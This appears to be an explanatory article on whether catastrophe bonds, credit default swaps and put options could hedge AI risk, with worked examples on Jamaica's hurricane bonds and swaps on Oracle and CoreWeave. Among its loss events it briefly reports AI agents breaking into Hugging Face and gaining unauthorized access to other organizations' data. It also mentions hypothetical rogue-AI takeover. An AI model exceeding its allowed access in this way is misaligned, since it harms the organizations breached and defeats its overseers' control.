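# Can catastrophe bonds, credit default swaps and similar instruments hedge AI risk?

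## What are people trying to hedge, and why are ordinary investments a poor fit?

A hedge is a financial position that pays when something else its holder cares about goes badly, as fire insurance does when a house burns. Large institutions trade several instruments that work this way. Investors in a catastrophe bond lose some or all of their principal if a defined disaster happens, and the money goes to whoever bought the protection. A credit default swap pays its buyer if a named borrower defaults. Investors, insurers and safety researchers worry about artificial intelligence for quite different reasons, and some of them have asked whether contracts like these could cover the losses they fear. Others have no particular loss in mind and want to bet on a pessimistic belief.

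Much of the argument goes back to *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution in which the economist Tyler Cowen asked why people who expect an AI disaster are not short the market. Short sellers sell borrowed shares and profit if they can buy them back for less. Cowen aimed the question mainly at effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good through evidence and calculation, many of whom work on AI risk. He listed ten replies he had heard and thought plainly wrong. Some people said they did not know when the end would come, or that it might come too fast for anyone to collect. Others asked why they should have to gamble, and Cowen answered that for a person with their views, shorting would be a hedge. He also argued that if disaster were coming, share prices ought to show some sign of it, and that they showed none.

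He renewed the challenge in August 2026 with a more modest trade. Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026) recommends spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on far out-of-the-money puts and keeping the rest of one's savings invested as usual. A put gives its holder, for a fee, the right to sell an asset at a fixed price until a set date. It is far out of the money when the fixed price is well below today's price, so it is cheap and pays only after a large fall. Suppose an index stands at 100 and a put with a fixed price of 70 costs 1. If the index drops to 50 before the put expires, the holder collects 20. If the index doubles, the holder loses 1, while a short seller loses 100.

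Cowen was answering the writer Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously, which would make shorting a terrible idea, but also sees some chance that AI kills everyone, which would make it pointless. Puts address the first problem because their holder loses only the fee if the economy booms. On the second, Cowen argued that most bad scenarios pass through stages of great alarm, when a holder could sell the puts well before the disaster.

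One critic replied that by the time anyone worries about a takeover, AI systems will already control all the infrastructure. In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), Cowen pointed out that this critic was a human who was already worried. He found it strange to claim to see the danger now and deny that other people, and markets, will see it too once cyberattacks and other incidents pile up. That is a fair reply to anyone who expects years of visible warning, but it shows only that investors would notice. They could be alarmed and still be getting richer, because an AI system capable enough to be dangerous is probably also earning its makers a great deal of money. *You can't really bet on doom*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes someone who bets on collapse in 2028–2030 and instead sees unprecedented growth, followed by a rogue AI and collapse in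 2032. A short seller in that story is right that a collapse is coming but is ruined before it arrives. A put buyer lasts longer but has to keep paying for new puts as the old ones expire.

### Why owning Nvidia does not settle it

The most common reply to Cowen is that people worried about AI acted on their beliefs by buying shares in Nvidia, which makes the chips that AI systems run on, and did very well. The journalist Matthew Yglesias recalls in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026) that safety advocates told him to buy Nvidia or to take a job at Anthropic for the stock, and that some of them recommend call options on index funds, which pay if the market rises quickly. As he describes their thesis, AI capabilities will accelerate in a transformative way, and this brings a nontrivial chance of human extinction. The acceleration matters far more to an investor than the extinction,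 so in market terms the opposite of the safety view is that AI is a bubble.

This explains the portfolios, but they are not bets on danger. If AI transforms the economy, Nvidia's shares could follow the same path whether people keep control of AI or eventually lose it, right up to the day they lose it. Someone who made money on the shares would have been right that AI would become big, but an optimist who expected no trouble would have made the same money. Cowen similarly objects to counting long positions because they earn a normal return even for a holder who is wrong about everything. Yglesias himself calls it a little embarrassing that the safety view is so hard to tell apart from AI optimism.

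AI shares can still hedge a different loss, the loss of income to AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a household that fears this. (Andrew Chen, of the Federal Reserve Board, supplied the specification, and AI agents wrote most of the paper.) In the model, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves the household's share of it, leaving the household 25% poorer. The same leap raises AI companies' share of all dividends from 15% to 32%. Because AI shares pay off when the household is poorer, it will pay extra to own them. With a 1% yearly chance of the leap, AI shares trade at 26.5 times their dividends and other shares at 13.3 times. If one leap in five ends in extinction, these ratios fall to 20.5 and 12.0, because nobody collects a dividend in those cases. The parameters are illustrative, but the direction of the result is clear enough. AI shares hedge against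 losing income to AI, and this hedge is worth less the more likely extinction is.

### Krishnan's imagined instruments

If neither shorting the market nor owning chip stocks fits the fear, perhaps a bank could build something that does. Rohit Krishnan tried this in "Betting on AI risk", an essay in his newsletter Strange Loop Canon. He accepts a good part of Cowen's case. A person who stays out of the market must believe not only that doom is coming but also that nobody else will be persuaded of it until too late, and Krishnan finds this an odd pair of beliefs. But he grants that a short seller can go broke while waiting for the rest of the market to come round. He suggests bets on more volatile prices, on crashes in particular industries or on higher interest rates, and then sketches some products that do not exist:

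- An **AI Collapse Linked Note**. A client with a few million dollars tells a bank that collapse is coming, by an unknown route and on an unknown date, and the bank writes a note that pays if it does. Krishnan thinks a bank would happily oblige, and charge a lot for it.
- A **Perennial AI Doom Swap**, in effect a catastrophe bond with no end date. The buyer keeps paying a premium, which is the regular price of protection, and receives a payout when an "event" occurs.
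- **Tranches**, or slices of a pool of losses, sorted by type of harm. Misuse of AI would form the equity tranche, the slice that takes losses first. Biological risk would sit in the middle, and societal collapse at the senior end, which takes losses last.

The Doom Swap pays out on an "event", a word Krishnan himself puts in quotation marks, without specifying what must happen, where, by when, or how much money changes hands. An ordinary contract can specify all four in a sentence. For example, the *Futures Glossary* of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, describes an option that pays $100 if a hurricane makes landfall in Florida before a stated date and nothing otherwise.

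Krishnan at first thought that doom must be tradable somehow and that the AI safety writers who denied it were mistaken. He came to agree with them about people who expect the day before everybody dies to look like any other day. These people expect no intermediate stage at which others come to share their view, so no position would gain value while it could still be sold. More generally, Krishnan decided that a bet needs a specific outcome and some sense of the path to it, and wrote that without those "there are no real beliefs you can bet on, only opinions".

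### Three different risks

Part of the confusion comes from the phrase "AI risk", which covers at least three things that would move money in different directions.

An **AI investment bust** means that spending on AI fails to earn its cost and heavily indebted companies cannot repay. Typically, a company would have borrowed to build data centers that it cannot rent out for enough to cover the interest. Markets saw a mild version of this in July 2026. Krugman, in *The Chips Are Down*, described "carnage" in part of the technology sector, and Situational Awareness, an AI-focused hedge fund, lost $35 billion in two weeks. Cowen, who reported that loss in The Free Press, did not find it especially worrying, and falling share prices alone are less serious than a wave of defaults.

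An **AI-caused loss event** is a specific accident, attack or failure involving an AI system that costs other people money or lives. For example, in the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later published a post-mortem (*AI #183*). Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, notes that after the break-in Anthropic checked its own models and found three incidents in which they had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' data.

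**AI takeover or extinction** means that humans permanently lose control to AI systems, or die out. This has no precedent, so the example has to be a scenario like the one above, in which a rogue system causes total collapse after a long boom.

A short position on the whole stock market fares very differently in each.

| Risk | What share prices probably do | How the short position fares |
|---|---|---|
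| AI investment bust | Fall sharply, since AI companies make up a large part of the main indexes | Pays well, if the holder can afford to wait for the fall |
| AI-caused loss event | Barely move, unless the event frightens investors everywhere | Usually pays nothing, even to the victim |
| AI takeover or extinction | Perhaps rise for years, then collapse or stop trading | Loses money during the boom, and any later gain may be impossible to collect or spend |

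The trade Cowen recommends works best against a bust, which people who expect transformative AI tend to think is the least likely outcome. It can also work before an AI takeover, if there is first a disaster bad enough to scare investors or make a government shut down data centers. That depends on such a disaster happening, though, and markets could rise instead. *You can't really bet on doom* mentions gradual disempowerment, in which economic value explodes while human life gets worse.

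The middle row also shows a weakness in one of Cowen's answers. He tells people who say they do not know which stocks to short that the risk therefore cannot be very systemic. This is often true of a loss event, but it does not help those who bear the loss. A break-in that ruins one company, or an attack on one hospital network, is a serious loss that may never noticeably move an index of 500 large companies.

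### Hedging, expressing a view, and some vocabulary

Whether a trade is a hedge depends on who makes it. The CFTC (2023) defines a hedger as someone who takes a position in the futures or derivatives market opposite to one they hold in the cash market, to limit the loss from an adverse price change. Suppose a bank has lent $10 million to a data-center company and buys protection against its default for 200 basis points (2%) a year. The bank is hedging, since it pays $200,000 a year and receives a payout if the company defaults on the loan. A fund that has lent the company nothing can buy the same protection at the same price because it thinks default is more likely than the market does, but it is betting on a default rather than hedging.

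Cowen's phrase "hedging not gambling" blurs the difference between hedging a loss and betting on a view. A put on the stock market can hedge a person's savings, or a job they would lose in a crash, but not their death. Someone who fears extinction and buys puts is betting that other investors will become frightened while the exchanges are still open.

Even a real hedge can carry basis risk, the chance that a contract's payout does not match the holder's actual loss. Risk.net's glossary entry *Basis risk* gives the example of a credit default swap held against a bond, where the swap's price may not track the bond's. With AI, the mismatch could be total. If an AI agent destroyed a hospital group's records in a month when technology shares rose, and the group had hedged with puts on a technology index, it would collect nothing.

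Counterparty risk is the chance that whoever owes the payout cannot pay. A bank that sells protection on AI companies may also have lent to them, in which case it would be weakest when its customers claim their payouts. Krishnan's Collapse Linked Note is the clearest example, because its holder relies on the bank surviving the collapse.

### Why ordinary insurers hesitate

The obvious product for the middle risk, the loss event, is an insurance policy, which avoids most of the basis risk because it pays the holder's own loss. There is demand for this cover, but most insurers are pulling back from offering it. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed in 2026 to exclude AI from upcoming policies.

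One reason is that insurers have no stable record of AI losses. An underwriter can price warehouse fire cover from decades of claims. The AI losses that Allen lists run from 812 Canadian dollars, for bad advice from Air Canada's chatbot, to the $1.5 billion copyright settlement that Anthropic agreed to pay. That range leaves no meaningful average claim, and Allen concludes that any premium is a guess. Insurers also know much less than their customers do about how those customers use AI.

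The other reason is that one event could hit many policies at once. Insurance pools losses that are mostly independent, so the many policyholders who have no fire pay for the few who do. But thousands of companies now use the same few AI models, and a single defect could affect all of them in the same week. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could handle one $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

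A few specialists do sell AI cover, in small amounts. Munich Re offers up to $50 million against errors by AI models. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* that the largest AI companies would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that limits in the billions are achievable by 2030, but only if the whole industry coordinates on areas such as incident data, catastrophe models and standards. Even those limits would be small compared with the losses in a severe hypothetical scenario from a report Kalinich co-wrote. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes that scenario, in which a single AI event causes about $100 billion in direct losses. Kalinich and his co-authors compared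 the problem with terrorism insurance after September 11, 2001, when insured losses of more than $40 billion led insurers to restrict cover until governments agreed to back them.

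## How does a catastrophe bond work, and when does it pay?

AI insurers have only recently begun to worry about one event hitting thousands of policies at once, but property insurers have faced this risk for decades. Hurricane Andrew struck Florida and the Gulf Coast in 1992 and left insurers with $15.5 billion of losses. Eight of them failed, according to the Chicago Fed's *Catastrophe Bonds* (2018). Insurers normally buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurance companies, but after Andrew they wanted more than reinsurers had the capital to sell. So in the late 1990s the industry began passing some of the risk to bond investors. A loss that would use up much of the world's reinsurance capital is small compared with the world's capital markets, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Insurance-Linked Securities and Catastrophe Bonds* (2022).

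### Following the money

A typical deal runs as follows, in the account given by Artemis, a news service that tracks the market:

1. The sponsor, the party that wants protection, signs a reinsurance contract with a special purpose vehicle, a separate company set up for the deal.
2. The vehicle sells bonds to investors and puts their principal in a collateral account, usually a money market fund that holds very safe assets such as US Treasury bills.
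3. Each year the sponsor pays the vehicle a premium. The vehicle adds the interest on the collateral and passes the total to investors as their coupon.
4. If an event meets the trigger conditions, the vehicle sells as much collateral as it owes and pays the sponsor, and investors lose that much principal. If no such event happens, the vehicle sells the collateral at maturity and repays investors in full.

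The vehicle is bankruptcy-remote, which means the sponsor's creditors cannot seize the collateral if the sponsor fails. According to Wharton's *Cat Bond Primer* (2021), this protects each side from the other's default. A reinsurer only promises to pay, and after a huge disaster it may face claims from many other customers too. Cat bond investors hand over the money before anything happens, so the sponsor does not depend on their ability to pay later. The holder of Krishnan's hypothetical Collapse Linked Note would not have this protection. The sponsor's protection still depends on the collateral keeping its value, which became a problem for four bonds in 2008 when their guarantor, Lehman Brothers, collapsed.

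A sponsor doesn't have to be an insurer. The owner of Tokyo Disneyland bought earthquake cover through catastrophe bonds in 1999, and New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority bought $200 million of storm-surge cover the same way in 2013. But sponsors like these usually need an intermediary. *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid* explains that vehicles under Bermuda's existing rules, which cover about 85% of global capacity, can write only reinsurance, and mainly for highly rated insurers and government insurance pools. In January 2026 Bermuda's regulator proposed a new type of vehicle that could insure companies and governments directly. Under the existing rules, a hospital group that wanted cover against a failure of its AI systems would probably have to go through an insurer.

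### A worked example

Suppose an insurer sponsors a three-year bond of $100 million. A risk model estimates an expected loss of 2%, which is the average share of principal that investors should lose in a year. The sponsor pays a premium of 8% and the collateral earns 4%, so investors receive a coupon of 12%, or $12 million a year. The table shows the cash flows if no event occurs, and if an event at the end of the second year takes 30% or all of the principal.

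| $ million | No event | Event takes 30% | Event takes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupon, year 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Coupon, year 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Coupon, year 3 | 12 | 8.4 | 0 |
| Principal repaid to investors | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| **Total received by investors** | **136** | **102.4** | **24** |
| Total premiums paid by sponsor | 24 | 21.6 | 16 |
| **Payout received by sponsor** | **0** | **30** | **100** |

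The $100 million would have grown to about $112 million if left in the same money market fund for three years. The bond's investors therefore end up $24 million ahead if no disaster triggers the bond in that time, and $88 million behind if they lose everything. The sponsor receives $100 million in the year of the disaster, after paying $16 million.

The loss multiple is the yearly premium divided by the expected loss. Here investors receive $8 million a year for a risk that should cost them $2 million in an average year, so the multiple is 4. The sponsor would lose money on this trade over the long run. It accepts the terms because the payout comes in the year when it might otherwise fail, and because a three-year bond fixes the price for longer than the usual one-year reinsurance contract.

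An expected loss of 2% a year could mean a 2% chance of losing everything or a 4% chance of losing half. To distinguish these cases, sponsors also publish the attachment probability, which is the chance of any loss, and the exhaustion probability, which is the chance of a total loss.

A multiple of 4 would be generous to investors today. Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026) gives an average premium of 6.63% and an average multiple of 2.29 for new bonds in the second quarter. (ILS stands for insurance-linked securities, which include catastrophe bonds.) At that multiple, the sponsor in the example would pay about $4.6 million a year instead of $8 million. The second-quarter average multiple reached 4.82 in 2023, when reinsurance was scarce and expensive. These figures are for risks that modellers have studied for decades, and an untested risk would presumably cost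 more.

The bond usually covers only the top layer of the sponsor's losses. The American Academy of Actuaries describes an imaginary coastal insurer that bears the first $100 million of losses from a disaster itself and buys ordinary reinsurance for the next $700 million. Its catastrophe bond covers 60% of losses between $800 million and $1 billion, and reinsurance covers the rest of that layer. The bond's attachment point, the loss at which it starts to pay, is $800 million.

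Sponsors use the bonds this way partly because each deal needs a new vehicle, lawyers, a modelling firm and a prospectus, an expense that is hard to justify for a small amount of cover. The average bond issued in 2020 was over $230 million and the smallest was $50 million. Investors also compare catastrophe bonds with high-yield corporate debt and want a similar chance of loss, so the bonds typically cover events expected once in 50 to 100 years. Most of them pay only once, whereas a reinsurance contract typically renews for a further premium after a claim. A bond like this could suit a rare AI failure that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but not frequent small claims such as Air Canada's chatbot refund.

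### Four kinds of trigger

The trigger determines how closely the payout matches the sponsor's loss and how long the sponsor waits for it. The Academy distinguishes four types of trigger. The waiting times given here are the Chicago Fed's averages.

| Trigger | What releases the money | Speed | Match with the sponsor's own loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indemnity | The sponsor's own losses pass a set amount | Two to three years | Closest |
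| Industry loss index | An outside estimate of the whole insurance industry's losses passes a set amount | About three months | Good if the sponsor's business resembles the industry's |
| Modelled loss | A computer model of the actual event puts the damage to an agreed set of properties above a set amount | Faster than indemnity, because nobody waits for claims | As good as the model |
| Parametric | A physical measurement, such as wind speed or earthquake magnitude, passes a threshold | About three months, sometimes days | Loosest |

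Most insurers now choose an indemnity trigger, since it leaves them with the least basis risk. Indemnity triggers accounted for 81% of the money raised in the second quarter of 2026, against 15% for industry loss indices and just over 3% for parametric triggers. They are slower to pay out, because the total loss isn't known until the insurer has settled its claims. Investors also have to judge how carefully the sponsor chooses its customers and handles claims, because they will be paying for its mistakes. The contracts normally force a final settlement even if claims are still growing, and the sponsor may recover nothing more after that. This could be a serious drawback for AI losses that end up in court, where claims can take years to resolve.

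With an industry loss index, investors don't have to study the sponsor's books, but someone still has to estimate the industry's losses, and the details of the method can matter a lot. In November 2010 American Family, a US insurer, sponsored a $100 million bond through a vehicle called Mariah Re. The bond covered tornadoes and severe thunderstorms and paid dollar for dollar once the industry's losses passed $825 million. American Family paid a premium of 6.25% a year.

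Tornadoes were exceptionally destructive the following spring. By the end of October 2011, AIR Worldwide, the independent modelling firm that calculated the index, had put the covered losses at $836.6 million, which would have cost investors $11.6 million. Four weeks later, AIR moved a Kansas storm from its "non-metro" category to "metro", which carried a higher weight. This raised the estimate to $954.6 million, and investors lost all their principal, $88.4 million more than they would have lost under the earlier estimate.

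A modelled loss trigger uses a fixed list of properties. After a storm, the modelling firm enters the storm's actual track and strength into software agreed in advance, and the bond pays if the simulated damage to those properties is high enough. This is quicker than waiting for claims, but both sides have to trust the model from the start.

Parametric triggers appeal mainly to governments. Many of the costs a hurricane imposes on a government, such as police overtime and lost tax revenue, never become insurance claims, so a trigger based on claims would measure them poorly. Governments also need money quickly. After Hurricane Matthew in 2016, the Caribbean's regional insurance pool, which uses parametric cover, paid Haiti a little over $20 million within 14 days.

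Indemnity triggers made up about half of all issuance between 1997 and 2017, a smaller share than they do now. In the early 2000s many investors knew little about insurance and preferred a parametric trigger or an industry index, which they could understand without studying a particular insurer. They became more willing to accept indemnity triggers as they learned the business. The first bonds on any unfamiliar risk would probably use a simple measurement for the same reason, although it is far from obvious what the AI equivalent of wind speed would be.

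### Jamaica's two hurricanes

A parametric bond sponsored by Jamaica paid nothing and then paid in full within 16 months. Jamaica first sponsored such a bond through the World Bank in 2021, with donors covering the cost, and replaced it in 2024 with a $150 million bond for which the government paid the premiums. The 2024 bond covered four hurricane seasons and paid investors a benchmark overnight interest rate plus 0.19%, and a further 7% a year for bearing the hurricane risk (World Bank, 2024). On the full amount, that 7% came to $10.5 million a year. The World Bank issued the bond itself, without a special purpose vehicle, and signed an insurance contract with Jamaica on matching terms.

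The World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) sets out the payout rule, which uses a grid of 19 boxes over the island and the surrounding sea. Each box has a threshold for the air pressure at a storm's center, which is lower in stronger hurricanes. The bond pays if the storm's center crosses a box while its pressure is below that box's threshold. Payouts range from 30% to 100% of the principal.

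Hurricane Beryl reached Jamaica in July 2024, two months after the deal closed. Insurance Journal (2024), citing an investor's note, reported that the storm crossed six of the 19 boxes without reaching the required pressure in any of them. The government declared the whole island a disaster area but received nothing from the bond. Robert Muir-Wood of Moody's said in Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond* (2024) that the pressure was one or two millibars too high in one or two boxes. The smallest possible payout was 30%, so Jamaica would have received at least $45 million if the pressure there had been that much lower.

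Critics took this as proof that the terms favored investors. A report for the Vulnerable Twenty, a group of countries highly exposed to climate change, argued that hard and specific conditions protected investors and left Jamaica exposed. Jwala Rambarran, a former central banker who co-wrote the report, called the arrangement "a one-way street". Storms in 2021 and 2022 had also done considerable damage without triggering Jamaica's earlier bond, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Jamaica's World Bank-brokered catastrophe bond fails to pay* (2024). The 2024 bond cost Jamaica 60% more per dollar of protection than the 2021 one.

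The World Bank replied that looser triggers would pay more often and so cost more. Michael Bennett, who runs structured finance at its treasury, said of the pressure threshold: "The parameter isn't the fine print, it is the print." Jamaica did not claim that the bond had malfunctioned. The Ministry of Finance's *Update on the Disaster Risk Financing Instruments* (2024), published within days of the storm, describes the bond as protection against a Category 5 or very intense Category 4 hurricane making landfall. Beryl's center passed 45 miles south of Kingston. The government had reserve funds, a credit line and separate insurance for lesser storms.

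The World Bank has the stronger argument on price, because cover for frequent storms costs more than cover for rare ones. But the critics have a point about the threshold, where a tiny difference in a storm's pressure determines whether the bond pays nothing or $45 million. Adding much smaller payouts for weaker storms might have made that jump less abrupt at a similar price.

The mismatch can also favor the sponsor. The boxes extend over the sea, so a very intense hurricane could in principle stay offshore, do moderate damage and still trigger a payout.

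In October 2025 Hurricane Melissa made landfall as the most powerful storm in Jamaica's history. Nine days later AIR Worldwide, the calculation agent for Jamaica's catastrophe bond, confirmed that the storm's path and pressure qualified for the full $150 million payout. AIR used data from the US National Hurricane Center (World Bank, 2025), so neither Jamaica nor the investors supplied the data that determined the payout. Jamaica had the money by December, partly because the bond used storm-track data that is available very soon after a hurricane. Artemis notes that some older parametric bonds used data that took weeks or months to settle and was sometimes revised.

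Melissa did an estimated $8.8 billion of damage, according to Caribbean National Weekly's *Jamaica gets US$200 million in hurricane disaster protection from World Bank* (2026). Jamaica received all $150 million of the cover it had bought, which was less than 2% of the damage. The gap came from the amount of cover rather than from basis risk, since a trigger that matched Jamaica's losses perfectly would have paid no more.

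In May 2026 Jamaica bought hurricane cover through a new four-year bond for $200 million. The bond has a modelled 3.86% chance each year of paying anything and a 1.08% chance of paying in full, with an expected loss of 2.48%. Investors receive 6.75% for the hurricane risk, about 2.7 times the expected loss. That is slightly less than they received on the 2024 bond, even though they had just lost all their principal on it. The new bond drew 25 investors, up from 15.

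### Why investors buy, and how big the market is

Investors came back because the bonds have paid well over time. An index of catastrophe bonds run by the reinsurer Swiss Re returned 7.7% a year from February 2002 to March 2026, according to Moneycab's *Markt für Katastrophenanleihen steuert laut Studie auf erneutes Rekordjahr zu* (2026). That average includes a 20% return in 2023 and bad years such as 2017, when Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria triggered 19 slices of bonds and put as much as $1.4 billion at risk. Investors still bought $9.4 billion of new bonds in the first half of 2018.

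Catastrophe bonds also attract investors because hurricanes do not follow the stock market. Shares fell heavily in the financial crisis of 2008, but most catastrophe bonds barely moved, apart from those that Lehman had guaranteed. A pension fund that already owns shares and corporate bonds can make its portfolio steadier by adding catastrophe bonds, so it may accept a lower premium than it would otherwise demand for the risk. However, the Chicago Fed notes that a major earthquake in the San Francisco Bay Area could trigger many bonds and hurt share prices at the same time.

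Investors' motive for buying catastrophe bonds therefore fits some AI risks poorly. A bond that lost its principal in an AI investment bust would do so just as the rest of an investor's portfolio was falling, so investors would want extra payment for that risk. A bond on a contained loss caused by AI, such as a failure at one hospital group, would keep more of the usual appeal.

Buyers are mostly specialists. Funds that invest in insurance risk bought 69% of Jamaica's 2026 bond, other asset managers 25%, and insurers and reinsurers 6%. The total invested in catastrophe bonds and similar vehicles rose 18% in 2025 to a record $136 billion, according to The Business Times' *Hedge fund money is reshaping a 180-year-old insurance model*. Premiums on new bonds have been falling as the money comes in, which is good for sponsors, but some in the industry worry about the amount arriving. The investment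 manager Twelve Securis warned that a premium that looks generous may be payment for a risk that investors have misunderstood.

Catastrophe bonds outstanding grew from $61.3 billion at the end of 2025 to $65.6 billion at the end of June 2026. By late November the total was $67.6 billion, according to Artemis' running count of the market, *Catastrophe Bonds, ILS, Reinsurance, Risk Transfer*. Sponsors had by then issued $22 billion of new bonds in 2026, compared with a record $25.6 billion in all of 2025. Evans (2026), in *144A catastrophe bond issuance set to break annual issuance record in 2026*, expected a new record for bonds sold under Rule 144A, the US rule for sales to large institutions. These bonds make up most of the market.

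Nearly all of this money covers natural disasters. In the second quarter of 2026, 81% of new issuance covered dangers in the United States alone, chiefly storms, wildfires and earthquakes. Brad Adderley of the law firm Appleby told Artemis that cyber risks now come to market regularly and that investors are growing comfortable with them. But in the first half of 2026, bonds on risks such as cyberattacks and terrorism raised only $385 million out of almost $18 billion, or about 2%, and all of that $385 million came in the first quarter.

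## How does a credit default swap work, and what do the swaps on AI companies protect against?

The risk of an AI investment bust would fit awkwardly into a catastrophe bond, but investors already trade it in large amounts through credit default swaps (CDS). Swaps on several of the main AI companies began trading only in the autumn of 2025. A year later, traders were buying and selling more than $9 billion of swaps on seven technology companies in an average week.

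### Premiums, credit events and auctions

Suppose a pension fund has put $10 million into the bonds of Oracle, a software company that has borrowed heavily to build data centers for OpenAI. On December 4, 2026, five-year protection against an Oracle default cost 393 basis points a year, according to *Oracle Anleihen*, an article on the German investor site AktienCheck. At that price, the fund would pay the seller $393,000 a year in quarterly installments. If Oracle meets its debts for five years, the fund gets nothing back. If Oracle defaults, the fund stops paying and the seller compensates it. Oracle, which traders call the reference entity, is not a party to the contract.

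The seller puts up no principal at the start, so the fund bears the risk that the seller won't pay, a risk that the sponsor of a catastrophe bond mostly avoids.

The seller owes money only after a credit event, which for a US company normally means bankruptcy or a missed debt payment once any grace period has run out. A collapse in the share price, a credit downgrade or a half-built data center that has failed to attract tenants does not trigger a payout.

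An industry panel, the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committee, rules on whether a credit event has occurred. Its members are banks and investment firms that trade the swaps, and its ruling applies across the market, so buyers do not have to argue with their sellers one by one. When Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023 and UBS took it over, the committee for Europe, the Middle East and Africa decided that swaps on the bank would not pay, according to a Reuters explainer published by the US news site KSL in October 2026. Buyers of protection on a struggling AI company could also go unpaid if a richer competitor bought it and kept up the payments on its debt.

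If the committee finds that a credit event occurred, the next step is to determine how much the sellers owe. Bondholders usually recover something from a bankrupt company, and the swap covers only the part they lose. To measure that loss, dealers hold an auction in which they bid for and offer the defaulted bonds, which sets a single price. If the price is 40 cents on the dollar, the seller owes the pension fund 60 cents on the dollar, or $6 million, and the fund still holds bonds worth $4 million. After Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, the auction priced its bonds at less than 9 cents on the dollar, so sellers owed more than 91 cents.

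Traders quote a swap's price as a yearly spread, but buyers of protection on weak companies pay much of the cost upfront. The contracts carry a fixed premium, normally 100 basis points a year for strong borrowers and 500 for weak ones, and an upfront payment makes up the difference between that premium and the quoted spread. Hedgeweek's *AI debt concerns fuel surge in credit default swap trading* gives an example from October 2026 for CoreWeave, which rents out computing power from data centers full of Nvidia chips. The spread was about 1,090 basis points. A buyer of $10 million of protection had to pay $1.82 million upfront and then $125,000 a quarter, which is the fixed 500 basis points. The other 590 would cost $590,000 a year, so the upfront payment covers only about three years of it. Traders do not charge for the full five years because they think CoreWeave may well default before then,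 and the buyer would stop paying if it did.

The next table follows that buyer through three outcomes. It assumes that bondholders recover 40% after a default, and it ignores interest.

| $ million | Default after 1 year | Default after 3 years | No default in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upfront payment | 1.82 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Quarterly payments | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| Payout | 6.00 | 6.00 | 0 |
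| **Buyer's gain or loss** | **+3.68** | **+2.68** | **−4.32** |

A buyer can also profit without a default, which matters for anyone who follows Cowen's advice to sell well before the disaster arrives. Oracle's spread was 144 basis points at the start of 2026, according to the Swedish business site Realtid's *Wall Street köper skydd mot AI-krasch*. Someone who bought $10 million of five-year protection then was still paying $144,000 a year in December, when a new buyer would have paid $393,000. The old contract had about four years left, so its owner could have sold it for roughly $800,000, allowing for interest and the chance that the payments would end early.

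### Turning a spread into a default probability

News reports often convert a spread into a probability, such as a 63% chance that CoreWeave will default within five years. The usual method starts from a seller who just breaks even. Suppose the borrower has the same chance of defaulting in every year, and call this the yearly default rate. On each dollar of protection the seller receives the spread every year. The seller's expected loss in a year is the default rate times the share of the bond's value that a default destroys, which is one minus the recovery. If the two are equal, then

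yearly default rate = spread / (1 − recovery)

The five-year figure is not simply five times this rate, because a company that has already defaulted cannot default again. Divide the five years into very short periods. The chance of surviving all of them is the chance of surviving each one, multiplied together, and as the periods get shorter the product approaches exp(−5 × rate), where exp is the exponential function. So

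five-year default probability = 1 − exp(−5 × yearly default rate)

For Oracle at 393 basis points, assuming the conventional 40% recovery, the yearly default rate is 0.0393 / 0.6, or about 6.6%. Over five years that adds up to 0.328, and exp(−0.328) is 0.72, so Oracle has a 72% chance of surviving and a 28% chance of defaulting. For CoreWeave at 1,100 basis points, the yearly rate is 0.11 / 0.6, or 18.3%, and the five-year default probability is 60%. Reuters gave roughly 63% from the same spread. Professional models also account for interest rates, payment dates and the prices of swaps with other maturities, which probably explains the difference.

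The 40% recovery rate is only a convention, and the implied chance of default depends heavily on it. The same spread on Oracle would imply a 22% chance of default if bondholders recovered 20%, and a 39% chance if they recovered 60%. CoreWeave's spread is higher, so its implied chance of default varies more between those two recovery rates, from 50% to 75%.

There is some reason to expect a low recovery if CoreWeave defaults. Thomas's *CoreWeave Eyes $4.5B Loan, but Bankruptcy Odds Rise to 21%* describes a new loan backed by chips that will serve Meta, whose contractual payments are expected to help repay it. Banks were discussing a yield of 7% to 7.5% on the loan the same week that CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded about 18%. CoreWeave's management plans to fund most of its further expansion with similar loans. Each pledges chips and contracts to a particular lender, which leaves less for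 the unsecured bondholders, whose bonds normally set the payout on a swap, to claim in a bankruptcy. The chance of default might then be lower than the headline number, but the payout would be larger.

### Why the implied probability is usually too high

The formula assumes that sellers break even, but sellers want a profit, especially for covering a loss that would probably arrive in a bad year for everything else they own. Buyers of new catastrophe bonds in the second quarter of 2026 earned an average of 2.29 times the expected loss. If sellers of protection on Oracle wanted the same multiple, their estimate of its five-year default risk would be about 13% rather than 28%. The 13% is only an illustration, because nobody can observe the right multiple for AI debt, but it shows how much of a spread could be payment for bearing the risk. *Oracle Anleihen* likewise calls the 393 basis points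 a price and not a forecast of default.

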